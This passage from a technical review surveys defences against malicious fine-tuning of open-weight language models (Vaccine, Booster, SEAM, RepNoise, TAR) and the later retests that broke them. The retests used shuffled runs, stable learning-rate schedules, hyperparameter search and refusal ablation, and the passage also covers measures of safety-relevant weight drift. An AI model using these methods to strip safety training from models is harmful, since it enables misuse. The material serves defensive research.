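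Vaccine trains only on refusals, so it needs no harmful answers. Its second pass nearly doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for Llama-2-7B. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) reduces memory use by disturbing only selected layers.

Vaccine gave modest protection when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and compared it with ordinary safety training. It lowered the share of unsafe answers from 52.6% to 42.8% with 5% harmful data, but only from 60.0% to 56.6% with 20%. The ordinary model was already weak, since 48.6% of its answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on film reviews alone. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 10 reduced unsafe answers from 54.4% to 44.2%, but accuracy on the film reviews fell from 94.4% to 89.0%.

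Huang and colleagues think drift is the main cause of the lost refusals. In their experiment, the ordinary model's embeddings began to drift quickly after about 1,000 steps of the attack, around the time its loss on refusals began to rise. The Vaccine model drifted less and kept a lower loss. These results fit their explanation, but Vaccine's training could protect refusals in some other way and reduce drift only as a side effect.

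### Booster

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also used harmful answers, which give the developer a direct view of what an attacker's training would do. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful data quickly lowered its harmful loss, which measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers. The loss fell even on harmful examples outside the training data. Fine-tuning on film reviews raised it slightly. Booster therefore tries to make the harmful loss fall more slowly. Its training loss is

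f(w) + λ · [ h(w) − h(w′) ], with w′ = w − α · ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

where f is the loss on refusals, h is the harmful loss and ∇h is its gradient. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the simulated step exactly α long. The part in square brackets is the drop in harmful loss that one such step would achieve, and λ sets how heavily Booster penalises it. By default, α is 0.1 and λ is 5. Each update takes three gradient calculations:

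1. Compute ∇f(w) on a batch of refusals.
2. Compute ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful answers.
3. Move temporarily to w′ and compute ∇h(w′) on the same harmful answers.
4. Return to w and subtract a small multiple of ∇f(w) + λ · [ ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) ].

Like TAR, Booster uses a first-order approximation.

In the two-weight model from the previous section, one step of length 0.1 lowers the attacker's loss by 0.095 when it starts at (1, 0), but by 0.001 when it starts at (0.01, 0). A single step is enough to distinguish two models with identical outputs. At (1, 0), the difference ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) is (0.09, −0.10). Subtracting it lowers w₁, which slows later attacks, but raises w₂, which moves the output towards the harmful value. The refusal loss f has to prevent this change in the output.

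Similarly, in the real model, ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. A Booster model therefore starts closer to giving harmful answers but moves towards them more slowly. TAR instead aims to keep the model far from harmful answers even after the attack. When Huang and colleagues tried to maximise cross-entropy after the simulated step, the model collapsed into repeating a single word. Similar instability led Tamirisa and colleagues to use entropy.

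In the main tests, the provider fine-tuned the hardened Llama-2-7B on film reviews mixed with harmful data.

| Unsafe answers after fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |
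| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

Booster did much better than Vaccine, but 250 harmful examples among 2,500 were enough to make half the model's answers unsafe. When the customer's harmless data consisted of general instructions instead of film reviews, Booster lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. The harmful examples in these attacks came from the same collection as those in Booster's training, which favours the defence.

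Hardening took 1.86 hours with Booster, 1.06 with Vaccine and 0.54 with ordinary safety training. Booster also used 57.9 gigabytes of memory, compared with 49.3 for ordinary training. The provider hardens the model once, and customers' fine-tuning takes no longer than before.

The results depend heavily on the settings. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, fewer than 9% of answers were unsafe after the standard attack. With α at 0.5, 72.4% were unsafe, compared with 31.8% without any simulated step. Setting λ to 100 was just as damaging. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that poor settings can make Vaccine fail too. Huang and colleagues found that the best settings differ between tasks, but a provider has to choose them before it knows what customers will train on.

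A provider can add further protection during the customer's fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues combined Booster with Lisa, a method that alternates between the customer's data and refusal examples and penalises large changes in the weights. They fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, 10% harmful and the rest mathematics problems. Afterwards, 38.5% of answers were unsafe with Booster alone and 2.0% with both methods. Adding Lisa also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 21.3% to 16.1%.

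### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine disturbs embeddings and Booster disturbs weights, so a developer can use both in the same training step. Huang and colleagues tried this in the *Booster* paper with only 500 refusal examples, a tenth of the usual number. Across attacks with 500 to 2,500 examples, an average of 41.2% of answers were unsafe with the combination, compared with 45.1% with Booster alone and 62.1% with Vaccine alone. The combination helped most against the smallest attack, where 6.0% of answers were unsafe, compared with 12.2% with Booster alone. Against the largest attack, all three rates were above 68%.

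The newest comparison comes from Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*. Their combined method, VaccineBooster, first computes the harmful gradient before and after a simulated harmful step, as Booster does, and restores the weights. It then computes the gradient on refusals with disturbed embeddings, as Vaccine does. The final update uses

g_s + λ · (g_h − g̃_h)

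where g_s is the gradient on refusals, and g_h and g̃_h are the harmful gradients before and after the simulated step. This takes about four passes through the model per step, compared with one for ordinary training. All the experiments together took about three hours on one GPU.

Akram and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B with each method, using 5,000 refusals and, for the simulated step, 1,000 harmful examples. They then attacked each version by fine-tuning it for one pass over 500 harmful examples. Every version refused all ten test requests before the attack, and the table shows the results afterwards. The moderation score is the average harmfulness rating from OpenAI's content filter, on a scale from 0 to 1.

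| After the attack | Vaccine alone | Booster alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Moderation score (lower is safer) | 0.411 | 0.401 | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing embeddings mainly makes the content of answers less harmful, while Booster's penalty mainly preserves refusals. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 4 lowered the combined method's moderation score from 0.340 to 0.221, which supports the claim about embeddings. Changing λ had no clear effect on refusals, so the claim about Booster's penalty depends on the comparison in the table.

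That comparison is very weak. With ten requests, the gap between 50% and 20% is three answers, which is not statistically significant. When Akram and colleagues repeated the combined training with the same settings, the model refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. They did not test a model with ordinary safety training, so the results do not show how much any of the three methods helped.

They also set λ to 0.001, while Booster's default is 5. In the original Booster experiments, even lowering λ to 0.1 raised the share of unsafe answers from 8.3% to 25.6%. The version labelled Booster may therefore have been little more than ordinary safety training. The 2024 experiment used 1,000 test requests and is better evidence that the combination helps a little, though only 10% of the data in its attacks was harmful.

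### SEAM

SEAM is meant to leave an attacker with a useless model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took up the aim of Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models, with a different mechanism. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless tasks. One step of harmful training with learning rate η changes the harmless loss by approximately

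−η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If SEAM can make it negative, each step towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at everything else. The training loss is

L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

with α = 1 and β = 0.01. L_ul falls as the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers. This gives the attacker further to travel, so more damage builds up along the way. L_up is the loss on refusals, which keeps the model stable while L_ul pushes it away from harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model performed close to guessing. When they left out the cosine, attacks no longer damaged its general abilities.

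Lowering the cosine requires knowing how g_a and g_b would change if the weights moved. An exact calculation uses the Hessian, a table with one entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large for a model with billions of them. SEAM instead computes each gradient twice, at the current weights θ and after a tiny shift, and uses the estimate

(1/ε) · [ (g_a(θ + εδ_a) − g_a(θ)) / ‖g_a‖ + (g_b(θ + εδ_b) − g_b(θ)) / ‖g_b‖ ]

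Here δ_a = ĝ_b − c·ĝ_a and δ_b = ĝ_a − c·ĝ_b, where ĝ_a and ĝ_b are the gradients scaled to length 1 and c is their cosine. Wang and colleagues proved that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to ε, but a very small ε causes rounding errors, so they chose 0.001. The cosine term roughly triples the training time.

SEAM was tested on Llama-2-7B with an attack of 250 fine-tuning steps on 1,000 harmful examples. A classifier rated how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 100. General ability is the average score on four standard tests. Before the attack, the original model scored 51.6% and the SEAM model scored 50.8%.

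| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 26.6% |

Weak attacks failed to make the SEAM model harmful, and strong ones reduced its answers to strings of disconnected words. After fine-tuning on harmless, ordinary tasks, the model scored at worst about 1.5 percentage points below the original, and sometimes above it.

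Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 while general ability stays above 30%. No attack in their main comparison met this test, but some in their other experiments did. Llama-3.2-3B reached a harmfulness of 17.5 with 40.4% general ability, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 with 35.5%. Llama-2-7B reached 11.7 with 49.7% when the attacker's data covered kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on. These harmfulness scores are far below those of undefended models. Llama-3.1-8B also lost 6.3 points of general ability before any attack, much more than Llama-2-7B did.

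An attacker can also try to protect the model's abilities by training on harmless data at the same time. Wang and colleagues added a harmless-task loss to the attack. As they increased its weight to 0.2, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and general ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Both changes favoured the attacker, and although the results fell just short of the threshold for success, heavier weights might have crossed it.

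Wang and colleagues found a collapsed model very hard to repair. Fifty passes through 10,000 examples raised its general ability only from 24.5% to 25.8%. This difficulty matters less than it seems for an open-weight model, because the attacker can restart from the original file with gentler settings.

SEAM does not protect against an attacker who skips fine-tuning. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly, succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM and 99% without it. Wang and colleagues lowered the success rate with SEAM to 36% by further training the SEAM model on 500 examples with more varied refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also obtained harmful answers from SEAM models without fine-tuning them.

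### The attackers these methods leave out

| | Vaccine | Booster | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Uploads data | Uploads data | Holds the weights |
| Disturbance used in training | Shift in embeddings, up to size ρ | Shift in weights, of length α | None, only the direction of the harmful gradient |
| Simulated attack steps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful share of attack data in tests | 0 to 20% | 0 to 20% | 100%, or up to 20% in mixtures |
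| Attacker's learning rate in tests | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 to 0.0002 |

All three methods shape the model only near its starting point, but an attacker can move the weights much further. Vaccine, for example, prepares the model for embedding shifts up to a limited size, which a long enough attack can exceed.

For Booster, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, made the limit precise. They showed that Booster's update is a special case of searching for weights around which the harmful loss is flat. They measure flatness as

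h(θ) − min of h(φ) over all φ within distance r of θ

where h is the harmful loss. A small value means that no move shorter than r lowers the harmful loss much. It says nothing about longer moves. Nguyen and colleagues note that defences fixed before fine-tuning may fail against many steps or large learning rates. Their own method, Antibody, therefore also intervenes during fine-tuning, by giving less weight to examples that look harmful. Only a provider that runs the fine-tuning can do this.

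The error bound in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* supports the same conclusion, because Booster simulates one step of an attack and a real attacker may take thousands.

SEAM makes the harmful and harmless gradients point in opposite directions at the weights it releases, but both gradients change as the attacker trains, and nothing keeps them opposed. Zloczower and colleagues similarly conclude that nothing maintains the protection after release in any of the defences they surveyed. Even a short attack may be enough to remove most of the protection. In *INSEP* (2026), 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning left every defended model tested, including the one using Booster, with a harm score within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

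## What happened when hardened models were tested again

The people who designed the defences produced most of the results so far, and they also chose the attacks and their settings. Three later studies attacked hardened models again. One repeated the developers' attacks with small changes, one searched for the most damaging settings, and one trained for longer. Nearly all the hardened models became harmful. The defences worked best against weak attacks, or where they had already made the model much less capable.

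### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested TAR, which trains a model against simulated 64-step attacks, and representation noising (RepNoise), which Domenic Rosati and colleagues published in 2024.

RepNoise tries to erase the information that a model would need to answer harmful requests. Its training loss is

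L_retain − α · L_harmful + β · L_noise

L_retain measures how badly the model predicts ordinary, useful text, and L_harmful measures how badly it predicts harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training makes harmful answers less likely. L_noise measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful examples is from random noise, and α and β set the weight of each term. If the activity looks like noise, it should contain little that an attacker's fine-tuning can use. Rosati and colleagues reported that a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

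Qi and colleagues repeated this test with the released model and the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the attack data differently in each of five runs. The original code had used one fixed order and had no other randomness, so every repetition gave the same result. With shuffling, the outcome varied from run to run. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

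TAR's results also varied between runs. The team attacked the released biology model, which scores about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. TAR's developers had reported that two of three 1,000-step attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Over five shuffled runs, the highest accuracy for each of the three attacks was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score of about 71%. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were correct but described only one possible outcome. An attacker can run the attack several times and keep the best model.

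Since these attacks lasted 1,000 steps, they undermine the developers' original claim about thousands of steps more than the revised one about hundreds.

The choice of training software also mattered. When the team replaced the developers' code with a widely used training program from Hugging Face, the attack made the RepNoise model as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR became more reliable too.

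An earlier version of the paper (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws in the original RepNoise test that may explain part of the difference. The attack code trained the model to predict the harmful answers, the questions and the blank filler added after short examples. Of the test items, 75.3% appeared in the data used for hardening and for the attack. The team therefore repeated the test with 4,986 new attack examples and 699 separate test questions, and found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the ordinary one.

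Qi and colleagues also looked into why some attacks on TAR failed. The first few training steps produced extremely large gradients, and the model's loss jumped. They suspect that the resulting weight changes were large enough to break the model. They then tried a schedule that raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later. With this schedule, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the model's accuracy on the biology questions every time, using about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, the same as before.

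Tamirisa and colleagues took a loss that stays high throughout an attack as the sign of a successful defence. The retest suggests that much of this resistance arose because the attacker's training was unstable at the start. Keeping training stable is routine in machine learning, so an attacker could overcome the defence without knowing how TAR works.

### Problems that the original scores missed

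The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and takes as its answer whichever of the four answer letters it assigns the highest probability. The first released TAR model scored 24.0% on biology this way. Adding a marker for the start of the text raised its score to 39.8%. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and took the answers from its full replies, accuracy was above 45%. These higher scores required no fine-tuning, so the model had kept much of the knowledge.

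The developers then removed many biology-related examples from the text that TAR trains the model to retain, and released a second model. This model scored no more than 28.1% in any of four prompt formats, but it had lost other abilities, many of which the developers had not measured.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR (second release) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
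| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The team tested TAR with and without the start marker in the prompt and reported the better result, so the table favours TAR. MMLU showed a much smaller loss than the tests that require written answers, possibly because the model only has to choose a letter. The model often wrote strings of unrelated words, even in reply to "What is microbiology?" It also answered harmful requests of other kinds more often, so the developers had weakened its refusals outside the area of knowledge they protected.

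The team then fine-tuned both defended models on harmless data. After training on just a hundred examples, the RepNoise model answered many harmful questions again. Training the TAR model on text its developers had wanted it to retain largely restored its accuracy on hazardous biology. Qi and colleagues argue that harmless data cannot teach a model hazardous facts, so the facts must still have been in the model. The argument is stronger for RepNoise, because the examples were everyday instructions. For TAR, it depends on the harmless text containing nothing hazardous, and the developers had already found unwanted biology text in their harmless data once.

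Qi and colleagues also criticised summarising TAR's results with an average. Twenty of the 28 test attacks in the preprint used the same method on the same dataset with different settings, so the two successful LoRA attacks hardly affected the average.

### Searching for the most damaging attack

The retests of RepNoise and TAR showed that a few hand-picked changes could defeat a defence. TamperBench, the benchmark that Hossain and colleagues built, automates the search for such changes. They attacked 21 models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, five of them hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. They used nine attacks:

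- Two fine-tuned the model on harmless text, one with LoRA and one by changing all the weights.
- Two did the same with harmful conversations.
- One used harmful conversations in French.
- Three combined harmful training data with wording typical of jailbreak prompts.
- One left the weights alone and altered the model's internal representation of the prompt.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, using earlier results to choose each new combination. The team kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost at most a tenth of its MMLU-Pro accuracy. They did not search for better settings for the attack on the prompt's representation, because each run took a lot of computation.

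Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. An attack that presented harmful requests as educational was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models. Plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, averaging 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 without it.

TAR did best of the five hardened models, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most questions in this test have ten options, so guessing scores about 0.10. Some of the loss was due to formatting, since the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its replies. When a second model graded the replies by their content, accuracy rose only to 0.24.

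The size of TAR's benefit depends on the judge. The main judge was GPT-4o-mini, using the StrongREJECT scoring rules, but Hossain and colleagues also used a smaller model trained to predict such scores. The smaller model gave TAR an average score of 0.41 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. By the main judge's scoring, TAR's model still refused an average of 38% of harmful requests after these attacks, while the undefended model refused 10%. TAR therefore made refusals last longer in many attacks, but an attacker who could choose among the attacks would still get a harmful model, though not a very capable one.

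The team also applied seven defences themselves, mostly with the settings from the original papers, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, which penalises progress in a single simulated harmful step, made almost no difference. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three other defences each had an average harmfulness score across the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Targeted Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 0.10, but their average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

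These comparisons may be unfair to defences such as Booster, which needs careful tuning and is meant for attacks with little harmful data. Hossain and colleagues therefore created a much weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned two defences against it, Booster and a simplified TAR with a single simulated attack step. Then they searched again for the best attack on each tuned model.

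Against the weak attack, tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences, tuned or not.

The result for Qwen3-8B is the best evidence in these retests that a defence can work. But it comes from one model, and the researchers had tuned the defence against the same kind of attack, so a different weak attack might work better. Nobody has shown that larger hardened models would be safer. Hossain and colleagues tested two larger models without added defences, and harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised their scores to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

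### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps training, which even an unsophisticated attacker can do. The developer has to choose a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker then decides how long to train. A developer who simulates a longer attack therefore gains little if the attacker can train for longer still.

Four of the six defences are meant to stop harmful training from making progress: Vaccine, Booster, VAA and an unlearning method that the team adapted to protect refusals. VAA disturbs the weights during safety training and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. The other two defences, CTRAP and SDD, are meant to make harmful training ruin the model. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to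 answer harmful requests with fluent text on unrelated subjects, so that undoing this habit should damage its ability to follow instructions.

The team applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then used LoRA to fine-tune each hardened model on 9,000 harmful examples. Each attack passed through the data three times, which took 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, which made 72 attacks on hardened models and 12 on the undefended originals. At 21 points in each attack, they measured how harmful the model's answers to 1,000 new requests were. They also tested its general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

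All 72 hardened models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The average rise in StrongREJECT score was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so the count of 72 includes models that remained fairly safe. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences had almost no lasting effect. The six hardened models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model with 0.528. (These scores come from the smaller StrongREJECT judge and a different set of requests, so they are not comparable with the main TamperBench scores.)

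The table shows four other attacks at the highest learning rate.

| | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The attack on the model hardened with Vaccine had the worst outcome for the defender, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP aims to make an attacked model collapse, but Zephyr hardened with it lost only about 7 percentage points of general ability. VAA spoiled the attack on Qwen3, because the model ended up roughly as accurate as guessing.

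VAA on Zephyr was the only defence that clearly held, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. Even before the attack, however, hardening had lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 66.4% to 42.5%. VAA did not do as well on Llama-3.1, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that the defence will work on another. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that their attack had a fixed length, and that a longer one might break VAA on Zephyr too.

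They conclude that most current defences delay malicious fine-tuning without preventing it. Their measurements suggest that even the delay is often short. In most attacks on hardened models, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same part of training as in the undefended model. The learning rate followed a schedule planned for all three passes, rather than one designed to find the shortest successful attack. The experiment used only one harmful dataset and one run for each combination, and did not include TAR, RepNoise or SEAM.

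*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that involve no training.

### Is a delay worth having?

Developers of these defences can reply that imperfect protection can still be useful, and Qi and colleagues agree. They compare a hardened model to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies both the attacker and the time. They also note that a defence could be worthwhile even if it only protected people who fine-tune a model in good faith.

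The results support this reply best for hosted fine-tuning. A provider can limit the number of training steps and screen out much of the openly harmful data, which makes an attack more like the weak one in TamperBench. Against that weak attack, Booster made a large difference on Qwen3-8B and a small one on Llama-3-8B. A provider would therefore need to test the defence on its own model, and it would still face the risk of data that weakens refusals without looking harmful.

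The evidence on whether hardening prevents accidental damage is mixed. One of the hardened models in TamperBench used CRL, a method that separates the model's internal activity on harmful requests from its activity on harmless ones. Its average score after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26, a modest improvement on the undefended model's 0.35, but CRL made no difference to the average under malicious attacks. RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples. Changing the training settings, as Kim and colleagues did, may help a well-meaning user more than either defence.

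Hardening could also stop someone who downloads a model, runs one standard attack and gives up when it fails. Some runs against TAR failed, and the attacks that succeeded often left the model with poor general abilities. It is hard to say how many real attackers would give up after one failed attack.

These results give little support for hardening as a defence against a persistent attacker who holds the weights. At typical hardware speeds, a 1,000-step attack on TAR would take on the order of an hour on a single H100, the type of GPU that Qi and colleagues used. Five runs would take an afternoon, and the more stable schedule made repeated runs unnecessary. A small team could also run TamperBench's 40 trials per attack. An attacker who succeeds can publish the modified model, and others can then download it instead of repeating the attack.

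## How parameters move during fine-tuning, and whether this predicts lost safety

Drift detection needs a measure of how a model has changed that predicts whether the model is still safe. The direction in which the weights move is more informative than the total distance they move, and so is the change in the model's internal activity on harmful requests. Kim and colleagues observed a link between distance and unsafe answers, but in later experiments, harmful fine-tuning removed safety behaviour while moving the weights less than harmless fine-tuning did.

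### Four ways to measure drift

If θ₀ stands for the weights of the reference checkpoint and θ_t for the weights after t steps of fine-tuning, the drift is

Δθ_t = θ_t − θ₀

This is a list with one number for every weight. Researchers reduce it to something they can compare in four main ways:

- Total distance, ‖Δθ‖, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.
- Distance per layer is the same calculation for each layer separately.
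- Projection, ⟨Δθ, V⟩ / ‖V‖, is how far the weights have moved along a chosen direction V. A safety direction is the change that safety training makes to the weights, and a danger direction is the change that harmful fine-tuning makes.
- Representation change is the difference in internal activity, h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x), when both versions of the model process the same prompt x. It depends on the choice of prompts.

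Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, and its safety direction is (0.6, 0.8). Two updates of equal length can then have opposite implications for safety:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the weights | (−3, −4) | (4, −3) |
| Total distance | 5 | 5 |
| Distance per layer | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| Projection on the safety direction | −5 | 0 |

Update A moves the parameters straight back along the path of the safety training, while update B moves them at right angles to it. Measuring how far the parameters moved, in total or per layer, does not reveal this difference in direction.

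Some researchers use "drift" to mean the loss of safety itself. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the fall in a model's average refusal rate across seven benchmarks. The four measurements are supposed to predict this fall.

### Why direction should matter

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, gave a mathematical reason to expect direction to matter. For small changes, they estimate the loss of safety as

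½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the model's safe answers respond to movement in each direction. If the only sensitive direction in the two-weight example is (0.6, 0.8), with a sensitivity of 0.2, then update A costs ½ · 0.2 · 25 = 2.5 and update B costs nothing. When Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers, they found a few very sensitive directions and many that hardly mattered.

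Springer and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning can damage safety because training does not follow a straight line. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random update of length 1 typically moves only about 1/84,000 along any given direction, so it would almost always miss the sensitive ones. But the gradient changes as the weights move, so an update that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions can bend towards them. Early in training, the distance moved into those directions then grows with the square of the training time t. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with t⁴, which means doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

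The proof assumes that the original model is already optimal on safety and that the path bends in this way. Springer and colleagues did not measure the bending, because measuring it would take too much computation, and their experiments did not test the t⁴ law. Seth and colleagues note that researchers dispute the idea of a small, separate set of safety directions, since one group found that the weight updates for safety and for general ability cannot be cleanly separated.

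Springer and colleagues tested an Overlap Score, which applies the formula to a compressed version of the weight change. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. When they changed all the weights, the score was higher for openly harmful data and for bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary data. It did not clearly flag 100 Alpaca examples picked for their similarity to harmful data, although these also damaged safety. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. This is a serious gap because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune.

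### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, asked how far the weights can move before safety fails. They took four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and shifted each model's weights in small steps along random directions. They scaled each shift to the length of the layer's weight vector, so a shift of 0.5 is half that length. At every step, they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model failed to refuse.

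Each model stayed about as safe as the original over some distance and then became unsafe almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the safe region the "safety basin". General ability behaved differently, declining gradually from the centre outwards. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition of the basin as the set of shifts (α, β) for which

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ threshold, with |α| ≤ ε₁ and |β| ≤ ε₂

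where S is the attack success rate, d₁ and d₂ are random directions, and ε₁ and ε₂ limit the size of the shifts.

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and plotted its weights after each pass through the data. Each pass moved the weights further from their starting point until they left the basin, and by the end the model answered 95.4% of 520 harmful requests. When the researchers added 100 safe examples to the data, the weights stayed in the basin and the model answered 0.2% of the requests.

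They also proposed a score, VISAGE, to predict how well a model would withstand fine-tuning. It averages the safety margin (100 minus the attack success rate) over random shifts of up to 0.5. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.3 and Vicuna-7B scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, their attack success rates were 85.2% and 89.2% respectively. The score ranked the models correctly, but the comparison covers only two models, and even the higher-scoring one lost most of its safety.

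The basin helps explain why damage can appear suddenly, but it does not give a safe distance for fine-tuning. It is defined as the region where the model is safe, so finding its edge requires testing the model's answers. Its width is also measured along random directions, which Peng and colleagues note are nearly at right angles to the path of real fine-tuning. A model might stay safe after a large random shift but fail after a much smaller one in a sensitive direction.

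### Movement in danger directions

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the weights moved along more relevant directions. For each model, they built two danger directions, each from a different dataset, by fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe examples and recording the change in the weights. They built the safety direction using DPO on pairs of safer and less safe answers. Moving the weights directly along the danger directions made all three models less safe. Moving them along the safety direction made two models safer but had no consistent effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already very safe.

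Qwen3-8B was then fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, and a separate model scored the safety of its answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Early in training, the projection on the danger directions rose quickly from 0 to about 6, while the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. The projection on the safety direction stayed near zero throughout, so fine-tuning was not simply reversing the model's safety training.

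The danger projections also rose steadily in the other five combinations of model and dataset, although Llama-3.1-8B lost safety more evenly on Alpaca. More data caused more drift. After training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, Qwen3-8B had a projection of about 8 and a safety score of 3.8. After 50,000, the projection was about 12 and the score was −0.3. No single projection value marks the point of failure, since the model was still fairly safe at 8 on Alpaca but had begun to collapse at around 6 on Dolly.

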